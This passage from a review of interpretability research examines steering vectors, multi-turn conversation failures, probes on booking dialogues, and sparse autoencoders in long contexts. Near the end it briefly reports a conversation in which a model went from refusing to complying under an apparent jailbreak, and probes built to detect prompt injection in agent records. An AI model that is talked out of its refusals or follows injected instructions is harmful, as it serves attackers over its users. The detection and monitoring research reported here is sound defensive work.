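In most real text, the evidence is also mixed. In *Stories in Space*, Bigelow, Sarfati and colleagues (2026) asked Llama-3.1-8B to rate how happy, sad or frightening a story was after each sentence. The ratings rose and fell with the plot, so the number of sentences alone could not predict them. Steering towards sadness also raised the ratings for anger and lowered those for happiness, which a formula with one concept and its opposite cannot represent. For quantities that vary by degree, *The Shape of Beliefs* (2026) found that steering in a straight line tended to distort the model's predictions, and that steering along the curved surface where the activations lay worked better.

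### Averages and exceptions

The formula describes averages over 100 sequences. As with the averaged curves for persona drift, the average can change smoothly even when behaviour changes abruptly at a different point in each sequence. If so, the tipping point is where about half of such contexts will have changed the model's behaviour, but it doesn't predict when a particular conversation will.

Steering effects also vary between prompts. In *Probabilistic Concept-Aware Steering for Trustworthy LLM Inference* (2026), steering at standard strengths had little effect on about a quarter of the prompts. Much stronger steering almost always had an effect but often made the text incoherent or irrelevant.

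Steering has no clear effect on some models, even on average. Bigelow and colleagues found this with phi-4-mini, a small Microsoft model. They suggest that the model may not represent the persona at all, that it may represent the persona in a way a single direction cannot capture, or that their method may have found a poor direction. *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* (2026) describes another possibility, in which a layer represents a concept in a form that does not line up with the model's output. In all these cases, *a* in the formula would be roughly zero, so steering would not move the tipping point, though the context could still change the model's behaviour.

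### How can steering be both constant and reversible?

The chakras conversation is a harder problem for the formula. Lampinen and colleagues found that after this conversation, steering Gemma towards "Yes" produced more "No" answers. No constant value of a can produce both this reversal and the normal effect. The S-shaped curve doesn't explain the reversal either, because it can shrink the effect of steering near 0 or 1 but not reverse it.

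The two results are compatible if a is constant only among similar contexts. In the persona tests, only the number of examples changed, while the format and the persona stayed the same. The chakras conversation changed the subject and the character the assistant was playing. A more general formula would let a depend on the context:

log-odds = a(x)·m + b + evidence(x)

If a(x) fell from 1 to −0.5 during a conversation, steering with m = 2 would add 2 to the log-odds at the start and subtract 1 at the end. Letting a(x) vary with context would also fit the consciousness conversation, in which the effect of steering did not reverse. But researchers would have to measure a(x) again for each new kind of context, so the formula would lose much of its predictive power.

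The sign of a(x) could change for several reasons, one of which is geometric. The steering term depends on how well the added vector lines up with the direction that currently carries the belief. If that direction rotates by more than 90 degrees, adding the old vector lowers the log-odds. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) lists such context-specific rotations among the possible causes of unreliable steering. Rotation may also have occurred in the persona experiments. When Bigelow and colleagues recomputed the persona direction with one example already in the context, its similarity to the original direction dropped suddenly. The original direction still steered as expected, so any rotation was evidently too small to reverse its effect.

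Later layers may also respond in the opposite way to the same direction, as Armstrong's attention heads did under a different system prompt. *Inverted Detection and Control in Steering Vectors* (2026) reports 15 model-concept pairs in which a direction detected the concept well but steered the model away from it. The concept a direction represents therefore does not determine the sign of a.

Yu, Li and colleagues (2026) argue in *The Answer-Basin Representation Hypothesis* that directions for properties such as correctness mainly track how probable the model considers an answer. Steering along one would then strengthen whichever answer the model already prefers. In a pretrained Gemma model, a vector built to favour correct answers favoured whichever answer, correct or wrong, was initially more probable. A conversation that changed the model's preferred answer would therefore reverse the effect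 of steering on correctness.

This explanation fits neither of the conflicting results well. Gemma's preferred answers after the chakras conversation were all wrong, but about evenly split between "Yes" and "No". Strengthening them should have pushed some answers towards "Yes" and others towards "No", but the overall shift was towards "No". In the persona tests, the preferred answer changes at the tipping point, so the effect of steering should reverse there, but positive steering shifted the whole curve towards fewer examples. Yu and colleagues worked with pretrained models and sets of separate questions, so their explanation may still hold in other settings.

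The effect of steering also depends on how researchers apply it. Bigelow and colleagues steered throughout the text, including while the model read the examples. Li and colleagues changed the activations at only the last few positions of a record of coin tosses. In two 8-billion-parameter models, 16 new tosses removed most of the effect, while an unrelated passage of the same length left it in place. In Qwen3.8-27B, the effect lasted about as well as that of real evidence. Even repeated steering can fail in long conversations. *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering* (2026) reports that a standard method's success rate fell from 36 to 10 per cent over 20 turns. Fading alone cannot explain a reversal, but it shows that the constant shift depends partly on the steering method.

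Steering may not reproduce the change that context would cause. Shih, Winnicki and Darve (2026), in *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?*, studied vectors that made one model put verbs into the past tense and another translate into Spanish. The effective vectors were 77 and 26 times as long as the typical difference between the models' own activations with and without a correctly demonstrated task. Vectors as long as that difference did almost nothing. If persona steering works similarly, it changes the answers through a different mechanism than examples do, and there is little reason to expect its effect to stay the same when the context changes.

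It would help to distinguish these explanations if researchers steered the model at several strengths after every turn and recorded the log-odds for each question separately. If Yu and colleagues are right, the effect of steering on each question should reverse when the model's preferred answer to that question changes. If the cause is a rotation or a change in later layers, the effect should reverse together for all questions on the same topic, whichever answer the model prefers.

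## When a model fails late in a conversation, has it lost the information or failed to use it?

In the persona experiments, earlier text influenced the model more as it accumulated. Many everyday failures look like the opposite. A user states a requirement, and a few turns later the model acts as if the user had never mentioned it. The model's activations may no longer carry the requirement in a usable form, or they may still carry it without affecting the output. Error counts show how large the problem is, but not which explanation is correct.

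### How much worse do models do over several turns?

In *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, Laban, Hayashi and colleagues (2025) split each of 600 tasks into pieces and had a simulated user reveal at most one piece per turn. In one example, the user asks how long it will be before Jay is ready for a snowball fight, and only later adds that he can make 20 snowballs an hour, that he needs 60, and that 2 melt every 15 minutes. Across 15 models and six kinds of task, performance was on average 39 per cent lower than when the user gave the whole task at once.

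Models kept 95.1 per cent of their original performance when they got all the pieces as a list in one message, so the rewording does not explain the drop. Two turns were enough to cause it. Most of the drop came from inconsistency. Each model attempted each task ten times. The score in its better runs (the 90th percentile) fell by 16 per cent on average, while the gap between its better and worse runs more than doubled. Every run contained the same information, so a model that solved a task in some runs could evidently use that information at least some of the time.

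Newer models still have the problem. Li, Li and colleagues (2026) repeated the test in *What if LLMs Ate Their Words* and found drops of 13.7 percentage points for GPT-5.6 Luna, 16.4 for Grok 4.5 and 22.4 for the small open model Qwen3-14B. The earlier 39 per cent is a relative drop, so it is not directly comparable with these figures. GPT-4o, the only model in both studies, lost about 28 points in the original and 19 in the repeat, so part of the apparent progress may come from changes in the test.

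How far accuracy falls also depends on the type of change the user makes. Tack, Laban and Neville (2026), in *LLMs Get Lost in Evolving User Intent*, simulated users who revealed details, revised them and switched between related tasks. After six such changes, GPT 5.5's accuracy on school mathematics fell from 99.0 to 80.5 per cent. Two task switches alone lowered it to 87.5 per cent, while two revealed details alone lowered it only to 96.0 per cent and two revisions to 97.0.

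Repeating the requirements recovers only part of the lost performance. In experiments by Laban and colleagues, GPT-4o's average score rose from 59.1 to 76.6 when a final message restated every requirement, but it scored 90.9 when given the same list with no earlier conversation. When Tack and colleagues restated the user's current request at every turn of a database task with two switches, GPT 5.5's accuracy rose from 65 to 75 per cent, compared with 80 per cent in a single turn. The latest message contained all the necessary information in both experiments, so something in the earlier conversation must have caused the remaining gaps.

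### Do a model's own replies get in the way?

The model's own earlier responses may be one source of interference. Laban and colleagues found that models often gave a complete answer too early, guessing the missing details, and then relied on those guesses.

To test the effect of earlier replies, Li and colleagues replayed finished conversations, keeping the user messages but replacing every reply except the last with "Acknowledged". The model then wrote its final answer again. On tasks with right-or-wrong answers, 303 of the 595 conversations that had failed now succeeded, but 195 of the 1,329 that had succeeded now failed. Filler as long as the original replies had almost the same average effect as "Acknowledged", so the benefit did not come from shortening the context.

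Removing earlier replies raised scores by an average of only 2.7 points across all models and tasks, because those replies can also be useful. Scores rose by 22.3 points on tasks that required calling software functions but fell by 13.3 points on coding tasks.

The team also replaced one reply at a time in 237 conversations where splitting the task had hurt performance. In 63.7 per cent of them, at least one replacement improved the result. The researchers tried about six replacements per conversation, so some of these improvements may be due to chance. When they reran 60 of the replacements with the strongest effects twice, only 43 had the same kind of effect all three times. Inside Qwen3-14B, helpful replacements changed later activations more than replacements that made no difference, but no single measure identified harmful replies across tasks.

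### Following one booking through a model

The most detailed evidence from inside models comes from *Lost with a Map*, in which Dokme and Heck (2026) studied eight instruction-tuned models with 7 to 72 billion parameters. They used two dialogue datasets, MultiWOZ and Schema-Guided Dialogue, in which users search for and book services such as restaurants and hotels.

Suppose a user asks for a cheap restaurant in the north of a city and later changes the area to the centre. The model has to write a database query such as "restaurant; price: cheap; area: centre". Here "area" is a slot and "centre" is its value. According to Dokme and Heck, the model accumulates both mentions of an area, then has to select the current one and apply it in the query. If it failed to select the current area, the query would contain "north", and if it failed to apply it, the query would leave the area out.

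They trained linear probes to read this information at different positions. Just before the model began its query, the probes identified the relevant slots fairly well, with F1 scores of 0.752 to 0.808 (F1 combines missed cases and false alarms, and 1 is perfect). So if the user had specified an area, the activations at that point would usually indicate it.

Probes identified the exact value with an accuracy of 0.961 to 0.993 where the user had stated it, but only 0.182 to 0.313 on the same 3,255 cases just before the query, three turns later. When the researchers added the beginning of the query up to the slot name ("restaurant; area:"), accuracy rose to between 0.618 and 0.942. The models seem to look up many values when they need them, without first gathering the whole booking in one place.

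This recovery depends on the kind of value. In Qwen-7B, once the slot was named, probes could read values drawn from a short list of options, such as areas and price ranges, with an accuracy of 0.82 to 0.98. For names, times and booking numbers, the accuracy was only 0.03 to 0.36. The model may copy those from the text piece by piece as it writes, but the probes do not show whether it does.

After a user changed a value, both the old and the new value remained readable where the user had mentioned them. Probes distinguished the two with an accuracy of 0.868 to 0.898 at the old mention and 0.885 to 0.941 at the new one. Just before the query, however, probes identified the current value with an accuracy of only 0.510 to 0.591 on specially written dialogues, barely above the 0.5 expected from guessing. More complex probes did no better.

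The larger models often selected the current value even when their probes failed to identify it. Llama-70B did so in 82 per cent of the cases its probe got wrong. The information must have been available to the model in those cases, perhaps at other positions or only once it began to write the value. A probe's failure at one position is therefore weak evidence that a model has lost the information.

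### Which mention controls the answer?

To find out whether the models use the original mentions, Dokme and Heck first blocked all later positions from attending to the words that stated a value. The models' accuracy in choosing the right value fell from 0.473–0.605 to 0.202–0.239, while blocking equally long stretches of other text changed it by less than 0.01. Blocking the value words hardly changed the probes' readings of which slots mattered, so the models still represented that the user had set a constraint but could no longer supply its value reliably.

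They then replaced the activations at the mention with those from a dialogue that was identical except for the value, such as "south" instead of "north". The models' average preference reversed in all eight cases, and the models produced the substituted value between 57.5 and 67.0 per cent of the time, up from between 8.5 and 12.3 per cent. Putting the same activations in the wrong place did not reverse the preference. This is strong evidence that the models retrieve values from the original mentions.

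A further test compared the same mention when its value was current and when the user had replaced it. The researchers wrote 214 pairs of dialogues containing the same two values at the same positions, so that only the closing words determined which value applied. They measured a model's support for the value in the first mention:

support = log P(first value) − log P(second value)

Masking the first mention lowered this support by 14.66 on average when its value was current and by 6.31 when the user had replaced it. Even the smaller drop cuts the odds of the first value relative to the second by a factor of about 550. Some loss of support is unavoidable because the mask hides the only mention of that value, but the difference between the two drops shows that a correction weakens the influence of an old mention without removing it.

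The balance also changes as the conversation continues. At the turn where the user made a correction, all eight models depended more on the new mention than on the old one. Four turns later, this difference was no longer statistically detectable in four models, and the other four depended more on the old mention. This doesn't show that those four had gone back to the old value, because the tests masked only the original mentions, and the new value might have appeared again by then, for example in the assistant's confirmation. The number of usable cases also fell from 727 to 334, so the later figures describe a different set of dialogues.

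### What goes wrong in natural errors?

Dokme and Heck then let the models talk to a simulated user and examined the constraints that were missing from their queries. They classified each omission by whether a probe registered the slot as relevant and, if so, whether the model preferred the right value once the slot was named. The table gives the percentage of omissions in each category:

| Model | Omissions | Slot not registered | Wrong value preferred | Available but unused | Unclear |
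|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-7B | 687 | 33.5 | 5.5 | 28.7 | 32.3 |
| Llama-8B | 365 | 41.6 | 7.7 | 19.7 | 31.0 |
| Mistral-7B | 173 | 35.3 | 6.4 | 11.0 | 47.4 |
| OLMo-7B | 314 | 18.5 | 2.5 | 55.1 | 23.9 |
| OLMo-32B | 133 | 41.4 | 3.8 | 15.8 | 39.1 |
| Qwen-72B | 424 | 35.1 | 8.5 | 30.9 | 25.5 |
| Llama-70B | 780 | 38.2 | 9.2 | 11.4 | 41.2 |

No single explanation covers most of the omissions, except perhaps in OLMo-7B. Still, the categories help predict what will fix an error. Adding only the name of the missing slot to Qwen-7B's query led the model to supply the right value in 93.4 per cent of the "available but unused" cases and 13.2 per cent of the "wrong value" cases. This result is not fully independent of the categories, because the classification had already involved testing the model with the slot name in place.

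Naming the slot also fixed 47.8 per cent of the cases in which Qwen-7B's probe had not detected it. The model could often still find the value in these cases, so it had not lost the information altogether. In Llama-8B, naming the slot fixed only 12.5 per cent of such cases.

In a smaller group of errors, the model uses a value that the user has since changed. After such a change, Qwen-7B put the old value in its query in about 4 per cent of cases and Llama-8B in about 14 per cent. Masking the old mention corrected 17 of 28 of these errors in Qwen-7B and 47 of 121 in Llama-8B, whereas masking unrelated text corrected only 7 to 11 per cent. The old mention therefore helped cause many of them.

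### Correcting the query

The study also includes a controller, built on these findings, that edits the model's query before it reaches the database. A probe on the model's activations indicates which slots should be present, and fixed rules fill them with values from the user's messages. The controller requires no further call to the language model.

Across five models, with 1,000 simulated users each, the controller raised the share of exactly correct queries from 31.8 to 62.1 per cent. The models completed the user's task in 37.1 per cent of conversations, up from 27.2 per cent, which was a smaller gain. Even when the researchers supplied correct queries, the models did so in only 42.3 per cent. Many failures therefore had other causes.

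Much of the improvement came from deleting constraints that were not part of the user's request, rather than from recovering forgotten requirements. Deletions made up 59 per cent of the controller's edits, and nearly all of them removed such constraints. Removing invalid entries alone would have raised the share of correct queries to 44.5 per cent. The probe also contributed. When the researchers replayed Qwen-7B's conversations, the controller produced 70.8 per cent correct queries with the probe's real readings and 58.6 per cent with readings shuffled between conversations. In a similar replay covering seven models, the controller restored 83.3 per cent of the "available but unused" omissions and 13.1 per cent of those where the model preferred the wrong value.

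Internal signals may also indicate when a model should reason for longer. In *Geometry of Divergence*, Liang, Yu and colleagues (2026) recorded one activation per turn and measured whether successive changes pointed in similar directions. The changes reversed direction slightly more often in failed tasks. They then switched on extended reasoning at turns selected using this measure and another of how widely the activations spread out. Success on simulated customer-service tasks rose from 24.1 to 39.6 per cent. The extra reasoning may have helped the models apply earlier requirements, but it could equally have helped with steps that were difficult in themselves.

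### What the causal mask explains

A later correction cannot change the activations at "north" because of the causal mask, so it is unsurprising that a probe can still read the old value there, especially since the word itself is at that position.

The mask doesn't explain why values are hard to read just before the query. That position can attend to the whole conversation, so a model could assemble the current booking there, but the eight models apparently don't do so in a form the probes can read. The mask also doesn't explain why old mentions keep their influence. Later positions can give them almost no attention, and a model that handled corrections perfectly might do that.

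### How models find earlier items

Even if the original mention stays intact, a model can fail because it doesn't find it. Finding it depends partly on entity binding, which links items that belong together, such as a restaurant and its area. Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger (2025), in *Mixing Mechanisms*, studied binding in nine open models, using texts such as "Ann loves ale, Joe loves jam, Pete loves pie", followed by a question about what one of the people loves.

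Earlier research had suggested that models rely on position: Joe is in the second clause, so the answer is the food in the second clause. Gur-Arieh and colleagues patched activations between pairs of texts designed so that different retrieval methods would give different answers. In lists of 20 clauses, position was reliable near the beginning and the end, but in the middle it often pointed to a neighbouring clause. The models also used a lexical method, which finds the clause containing "Joe", and a reflexive method, which uses a direct pointer to the answer word. The team combined the three in a formula:

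score of an item = broad positional peak + narrow lexical peak + narrow reflexive peak

In Gemma 2 2B, this matched the model's answer probabilities with an average similarity of 0.95 on a scale from 0 to 1. A formula using only an exact position reached 0.44, slightly worse than treating all the items as equally likely.

These signals weakened in longer contexts. When the researchers added a total of 10,000 tokens of filler between the clauses, the lexical method had less effect, and position became almost useless for the first half of the list, except for the first item. The words were still in the context, but the model had less precise ways of finding them, so the choice between "lost" and "unused" is too simple in such cases.

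Retrieval heads, the few attention heads that copy relevant words from far back in the context, also play a part. *Does RoPE Prevent or Degrade Retrieval Heads?* (2026) describes earlier work in which switching them off made long-context recall collapse. *From Interpretability to Performance* (2026) adds evidence that they matter, reporting that training improved four models' long-context performance by using, as a contrast, responses generated with these heads disabled.

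Ye, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *DySCO*, examined how these heads behave as the context grows. Qwen3-8B had to follow a path through a list of connections, finding the right one at each step. Its accuracy per step fell from over 90 per cent in short lists to about 20 per cent at 32,000 tokens. At most steps, the retrieval heads still ranked the right connection in the top 5 per cent, but the share of attention they gave it fell sharply, as one would expect if the growing number of other tokens dilutes the softmax weights. The top 5 per cent of a long list can include many wrong connections, so this ranking doesn't show that the heads had singled out the right one.

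The team then used the retrieval heads to select relevant tokens and increased all heads' attention to them. If the selected tokens have 10 per cent of a head's attention, tripling their weight raises their share to 25 per cent. Without any training, the method improved results on two difficult benchmarks at 128,000 tokens by up to a relative 25 per cent. This is good evidence that some long-context failures come from giving available information too little weight.

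### Do short bookings tell us about 100,000 tokens?

The simulated booking conversations answer this question only in part, because they were short. They had at most 30 turns, and the figures Dokme and Heck give for a comparison method imply an average prompt of only about 600 tokens. A context of 100,000 tokens is more than 150 times as long.

The activations at earlier mentions should stay intact in conversations of any length, as long as the text remains in the context. If an agent's software deletes or condenses the early messages, the model may lose the information. The proportions of different errors are much less likely to stay the same in longer conversations. In a booking dialogue, the model usually has to choose between one old value and one new value, whereas a long coding session may contain twenty versions of the same file. Diluted attention and weaker binding could also make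 retrieval failures far more common than in a short dialogue.

The eight models also wrote their queries without extended reasoning. A reasoning model could write out the current booking first, as some models did with the counts in the coin-toss experiments, so that it wouldn't have to retrieve every value while writing the query. This may not help, since the two reasoning models that Laban and colleagues tested lost about as much performance as the others.

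The evidence closest to 100,000 tokens is the improvement from increasing attention at 128,000 tokens, but Ye and colleagues measured the retrieval heads themselves only up to 32,000. Their tasks also involved finding text, not deciding which of several instructions still applied. It is therefore unclear whether an old instruction keeps its influence over such distances, and whether similar retrieval problems contributed to the changes in refusal with 200,000 tokens of padding.

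## Do sparse autoencoders still describe activations well in long contexts?

Researchers can train a probe to find a value in a booking dialogue because they know which value to look for. They may not know what matters in an agent session of 100,000 tokens. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a standard tool for such cases because it breaks activations down into features that nobody has to choose beforehand. But researchers usually train SAEs on much shorter texts, and the training objective ignores token order.

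### What the training objective assumes

An SAE converts an activation x into a list z of feature activations, most of them zero. It then rebuilds x by multiplying z by a dictionary D, which holds one direction per feature. Training minimises this loss over T tokens:

loss = (1 ÷ T) × sum over tokens of [ |x − Dz|² + λ × R(z) ]

The first term is the reconstruction error. R(z) is a penalty that grows with the number or strength of the active features, and λ sets its weight. Suppose R counts active features and λ is 0.02. If the error is 0.5 with 20 active features and 0.4 with 30, the total losses are 0.9 and 1.0, so using 20 is better under this loss. Some designs have no penalty and keep only the K strongest features.

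Lubana, Rager and colleagues (2025), in *Priors in Time*, argue that this objective contains an assumption about language. Minimising the loss is equivalent to finding the most probable feature activations in a statistical model, where the penalty expresses what we expect of z before looking at the data. The penalty has a separate term for each token, and adding such terms corresponds to multiplying probabilities:

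P(z₁, …, z_T) ∝ exp(−λR(z₁)) × … × exp(−λR(z_T))

The factors all have the same form, so under the model each token's features are independent of every other token's and come from the same distribution. If a "French text" feature were active at one token, it would be no more likely to be active at the next. The expected number of active features would also be the same at token 10 and token 10,000.

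Neither assumption fits a conversation, in which the topic, language and speaker carry over between tokens. The SAE objective does nothing to encourage features that persist, but an SAE can still produce them because each activation it encodes already contains information from earlier text. Luo, Espinosa Zarlenga and Jamnik (2026), in *Persistent Sparse Autoencoders*, found such persistence in ordinary SAEs. After a feature had been active, later activations stayed more aligned with its direction than usual. This effect faded much more slowly in real documents than in sentences strung together from different documents.

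### How activations change with position

Lubana and colleagues tested the assumptions on two pretrained models. They first estimated the intrinsic dimension of the activations at each position, which is roughly the number of independent ways those activations vary from text to text. This dimension rose steadily with position, but it hardly changed in an artificial signal with constant statistics. Later activations therefore seem to contain more information, so describing them accurately should require more features.

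They then measured how much of each activation's variance combinations of earlier activations from the same text could explain. With 500 tokens of context, they could explain up to 80 per cent. In a space of 2,304 dimensions, the size used by Gemma 2 2B, 500 random directions would explain only about 22 per cent of the variance of a random vector, so the result is strong evidence that activations in the same text are not independent.

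An SAE with a fixed feature budget can split one structure into many features. Lubana and colleagues prove that when activations lie on a smooth surface whose dimension is at least as large as the budget, an SAE with low error must use different sets of features for some points that are very close together.

For example, suppose the activations lie on a circle and the SAE can use only one feature at a time. Eight features spaced 45 degrees apart explain about 95 per cent of the variance. However, neighbouring points on either side of the boundary where one feature takes over from another share no feature, and the list of features does not show that they belong to one circle. An SAE might split up the days of the week in this way in a chat about somebody's plans.

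The proof applies only where the dimension reaches the budget. Many SAEs also apply their budget as an average over tokens, which gives them some room to use more features for richer activations later in a text.

### Reconstruction error at later positions

Two tests from 2024 suggest that the practical loss is modest, at least up to about 8,000 tokens. In *Llama Scope*, He, Shu and colleagues (2024) trained SAEs on activations from Llama-3.1-8B, using documents cut to 1,024 tokens, and then tested the SAEs on 166 documents of 8,192 tokens. In the last 1,024 tokens, the reconstruction error was 12 per cent higher than on the training data, and the average number of active features had risen from 50 to 55. The error had roughly levelled off by that point. The long documents came from a different collection than the training text, so differences in content may explain part of the increase in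 error.

*Gemma Scope* (Lieberum, Rajamanoharan et al., 2024) avoided that problem by comparing positions within 1,024-token texts of the same kind as the training data. In the residual stream of Gemma 2 9B, the SAEs' error rose rapidly over the first few tokens, then more slowly until it levelled off. For attention outputs it was almost flat after 100 tokens, and for MLP outputs it peaked around the tenth token and then fell slightly. The early rise fits the finding that activations become richer with position, but the plateau suggests that SAEs do not keep getting worse at the same rate.

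Most of these SAEs were trained on activations from pretrained models. Both teams also tested them on aligned versions of the same models and found that they transferred well. In the Llama tests, which used real chat histories, only the last-layer SAEs did clearly worse. Lieberum and colleagues left multi-turn conversations to future work.

Google DeepMind (2025) released a newer suite, Gemma Scope 2, in December 2025. It covers Gemma 3, the model family in which a factuality direction reversed during conversations. Researchers could use the suite to check whether individual features reverse in a similar way.

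### Accurate reconstruction does not fix a feature's meaning

A low reconstruction error shows that the active features add up to approximately the right activation, but not that each feature still represents the same thing. If a feature for true statements came to mark false ones during a conversation, the SAE could still reconstruct the activations equally well, even though the feature's label would now be wrong.

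The error also combines everything in the activation, much of which may be irrelevant to safety. An SAE could completely lose a signal that accounts for 1 per cent of the variance, and the variance explained would fall only from 80 to 79 per cent.

Labels can also be misleading in short texts. *Beyond Token Scale* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) explains that a feature that seems to detect backtracking, where a model abandons one line of reasoning and tries another, may really respond to the word "wait", which also appears in requests such as "wait by the entrance". When the researchers removed such verbal cues, two SAEs that encode individual tokens detected less than 5 per cent of the backtracking, while one that encodes the average activation over a chunk of text detected 66 per cent.

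In a random sample of features from the chunk-based SAE, 34.8 per cent represented a high-level concept, compared with 17.2 per cent for a standard SAE. These results show that the size of the text unit affects which features an SAE learns. But they provide little evidence about long contexts, because the training chunks were at most 512 tokens long and the model processed each one without the text before it.

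Researchers could test whether a feature keeps its meaning by describing it from how it activates on short texts, then checking whether the description still predicts its activations thousands of tokens into a conversation. Neither of the 2024 reconstruction tests did this.

### Separating predictable information from new information

Lubana and colleagues propose a method called temporal feature analysis, which splits each activation in two:

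activation = predictable part + novel part

An attention layer computes the predictable part of each activation from earlier activations in the text, and a standard sparse code describes the remainder. The method assumes independence between tokens only for this remainder, so information that carries over from earlier tokens no longer violates the assumption. The researchers acknowledge that even the remainder may not be fully independent.

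On Gemma 2 2B, the method explained 79 per cent of the variance on web text, about the same as the best standard SAEs, but its codes represented different things. In 50 synthetic stories with clear event boundaries, the predictable part was much more similar for two tokens from the same event than for tokens from different events. Standard SAEs tended to group tokens by the words themselves.

To measure this more generally, the team separated the slowly changing part of the activations from the rapidly changing part. On a scale where 1 means an identical pattern of similarities between tokens, the predictable code scored 0.75 against the slow part. Standard SAEs scored 0.35 to 0.37 against the slow part and 0.54 against the fast part. This is good evidence that standard SAEs describe passing details better than lasting context.

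The method also worked on chats with an aligned version of Gemma, although it was trained on the pretrained version. The predictable part separated the user's text from the assistant's and changed smoothly over each conversation. But the test used only the first 350 tokens of each conversation, and most of these excerpts contained a single turn.

The predictable part is also hard to interpret, because it is not a short list of active features. There is little causal evidence so far. In one test, the model read a 500-token random walk through a small network of words and learned which words were neighbours. Replacing the predictable code with that of another word changed the model's next prediction as intended for four of nine words, while replacing the other codes did not work for any word.

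Luo and colleagues trained the method themselves and got worse results than Lubana and colleagues. It explained 62 per cent of the variance in Gemma 2 2B, compared with 73 per cent for a standard SAE, and needed about a billion extra parameters. They used half as many training tokens, which may explain some of the difference.

### Giving each feature its own memory

Luo and colleagues' own method, the persistent SAE, is much simpler. Each feature has a state that combines its previous state with its activation at the current token:

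new state = λ × previous state + (1 − λ) × current activation

Here λ is a number between 0 and 1 that measures how long a feature persists, not the penalty weight in the SAE loss. If λ is 0.9 and a feature has an activation of 10 at one token and 0 afterwards, its state is 1 at that token, then 0.9, then 0.81, and is below half its initial value seven tokens after the first. The SAE reconstructs the model's activation from these states and learns a λ for each feature during training. In the small model Pythia-160M, the median λ is only about 0.13, so the states of most features decay almost immediately.

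The persistent SAE and a standard SAE each explained 73 per cent of the variance in Gemma 2 2B's activations, but the persistent SAE used about 560 non-zero states to rebuild each activation, while the standard SAE used about 20 features. When Luo and colleagues limited both to the 20 largest values per token, the persistent SAE explained 69 per cent and the standard SAE 72 per cent.

The slowest 1 per cent of features seem to track broad context. When researchers spliced together exam questions on different subjects, a probe using a small share of the slowest features identified the current subject nearly as well as a probe using features chosen with the subject labels. Automatic descriptions predicted the activity of slow features less well (a score of 0.79) than that of fast features (0.89). This may be partly because the scoring method is based on individual tokens, while slow features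 respond to a topic over a whole passage.

Luo and colleagues also tested whether slow features could help detect prompt injection, where text that an agent reads contains a malicious instruction. They gave Gemma 2 2B records of an agent's work, trained probes at the end of the untrusted text, and applied the same probes up to 350 tokens later. Probes on fast features and standard SAEs worked best at first but declined towards chance, while probes on slow features declined less. Steering along a direction built from slow features also had the largest effect on whether Gemma reported an injection.

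Luo and colleagues suggest that this result occurs because slow features retain earlier activations and because they become active again later. Based on the formula, the second reason seems to matter more. The slowest of the Gemma features they list as examples has a λ of 0.918, which halves its state about every eight tokens, so practically nothing of the original activation would remain after 350 tokens. Unless some features are much slower than that, the signal must survive mainly because the model's later activations still contain it. Also, 350 tokens is only a few paragraphs, and the experiment concerns a separate monitoring model rather than the agent itself.

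### One set of features for each turn

Another problem with long contexts is the number of feature activations a researcher has to examine. If 128 features are active at each token, a 10,000-token conversation has 1.28 million activations. If 128 features are active for each turn instead, and the same conversation has 50 turns, there are 6,400.

In *Turn-Averaged SAEs for Feature Discovery and Long-Context Attribution*, Der, Kamath and Thompson (2026) average the model's activations over all the tokens in each user or assistant message, which they call a turn, before training the SAE. Averaging is meant to cancel out most details of individual words while keeping properties such as topic and tone, which are present at many positions. They used Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct, an aligned model, and real chat messages.

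The table gives the reconstruction error as a share of the activations' mean squared size, so always guessing zero would score 1:

| SAE | Error on turn averages | Error on single tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Turn-averaged | 0.097 | 1.799 |
| Per-token | 0.355 | 0.162 |
| Nested | 0.116 | 0.167 |

The per-token SAE has a high error on averages because it wasn't trained on them. The difference between 0.097 and 0.355 therefore shows that averages need their own SAE, but not that a per-token SAE describes a message badly when it processes the tokens one by one. The nested SAE learns both tasks, using half of its features for averages and all of them for single tokens.

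Averaging feature activations over a turn discards word order and the position of each feature. It also dilutes features that are active only briefly. An activation of 10 at a single token adds only 0.05 to the average over a 200-token turn, so one malicious sentence in a long tool output, or a single "not", could disappear. Language models sometimes concentrate information at particular tokens, such as the full stop at the end of a sentence, and an average gives these tokens no extra weight.

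Der and colleagues tested both per-token features (using each feature's highest activation in the turn) and turn-averaged ones. When a judge model had to pick which of ten texts matched a list of feature descriptions, it was right 95.0 per cent of the time with per-token features and 73.9 per cent with turn-averaged ones. But when the judge compared how fully two lists described a turn's general characteristics, it preferred the turn-averaged list 87.9 per cent of the time.

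The second result depends on how the researchers prompted the judge. When they wrote the beginning of the judge's answer, the turn-averaged features won only 49.1 per cent of the time, but they won most comparisons in three other set-ups. They also scored slightly higher on a measure based on the similarity between feature descriptions and a summary of the turn.

In an example Der and colleagues chose by hand to illustrate the contrast between turn-averaged and per-token SAEs, an assistant wrongly stated that 95 is the highest number below 100 without the digit 9. The turn-averaged SAE had an active feature for wrong answers to this kind of puzzle, while the only active features in the per-token SAE were for digits and arithmetic.

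### Attribution graphs with turns as nodes

Turn-averaged features also allow an attribution graph to cover a whole conversation, whereas the graphs traced in Claude covered short prompts. Each node is a feature in one turn at one layer. An arrow's weight is the source feature's activation times the average effect of that feature's direction on the target feature. With four layers, the 50-turn conversation would have about 25,600 possible feature nodes instead of about 5 million.

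Der and colleagues built such a graph for a 14-turn conversation in which the model went from refusing requests to complying, and then to producing repetitive nonsense. They pruned the graph from 10.4 million arrows to about 110,000, then selected a readable part by hand. This part connected the repetitive output to a feature for jailbreak attempts, and that feature to earlier ones for nuclear weapons and safety disclaimers. This is a plausible account of one conversation, but they did not test it by removing those features and checking whether the nonsense stopped.

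A more systematic test used a system prompt with 12 paragraphs, each containing a different instruction. The researchers asked eight questions, each related to one paragraph, and compared the resulting graphs with the graph for a neutral request. The relevant paragraph's share of the influence rose every time, but only by 0.3 to 1.8 percentage points. For example, the mathematics paragraph's share rose from 6.2 to 7.0 per cent when the user asked for a multiplication. Per-token and nested SAEs gave similar results, so averaging made the graph smaller but did not make the relevant instruction easier to identify.

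The team also added feature directions to the model's activations and measured the effects on later features. In 300 conversations, the graphs' arrows almost always predicted whether the effect would be positive or negative. Their weights predicted its size less well, and the turn-averaged graphs did worst. For all three kinds of SAE, the agreement weakened as conversations grew from two to six turns. Der and colleagues say this is consistent with longer conversations accumulating more nonlinear effects, which the graphs' linear approximation leaves out. If the trend continues, graphs of 50-turn conversations could be compact but considerably less accurate.

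### Documents of 30,000 tokens

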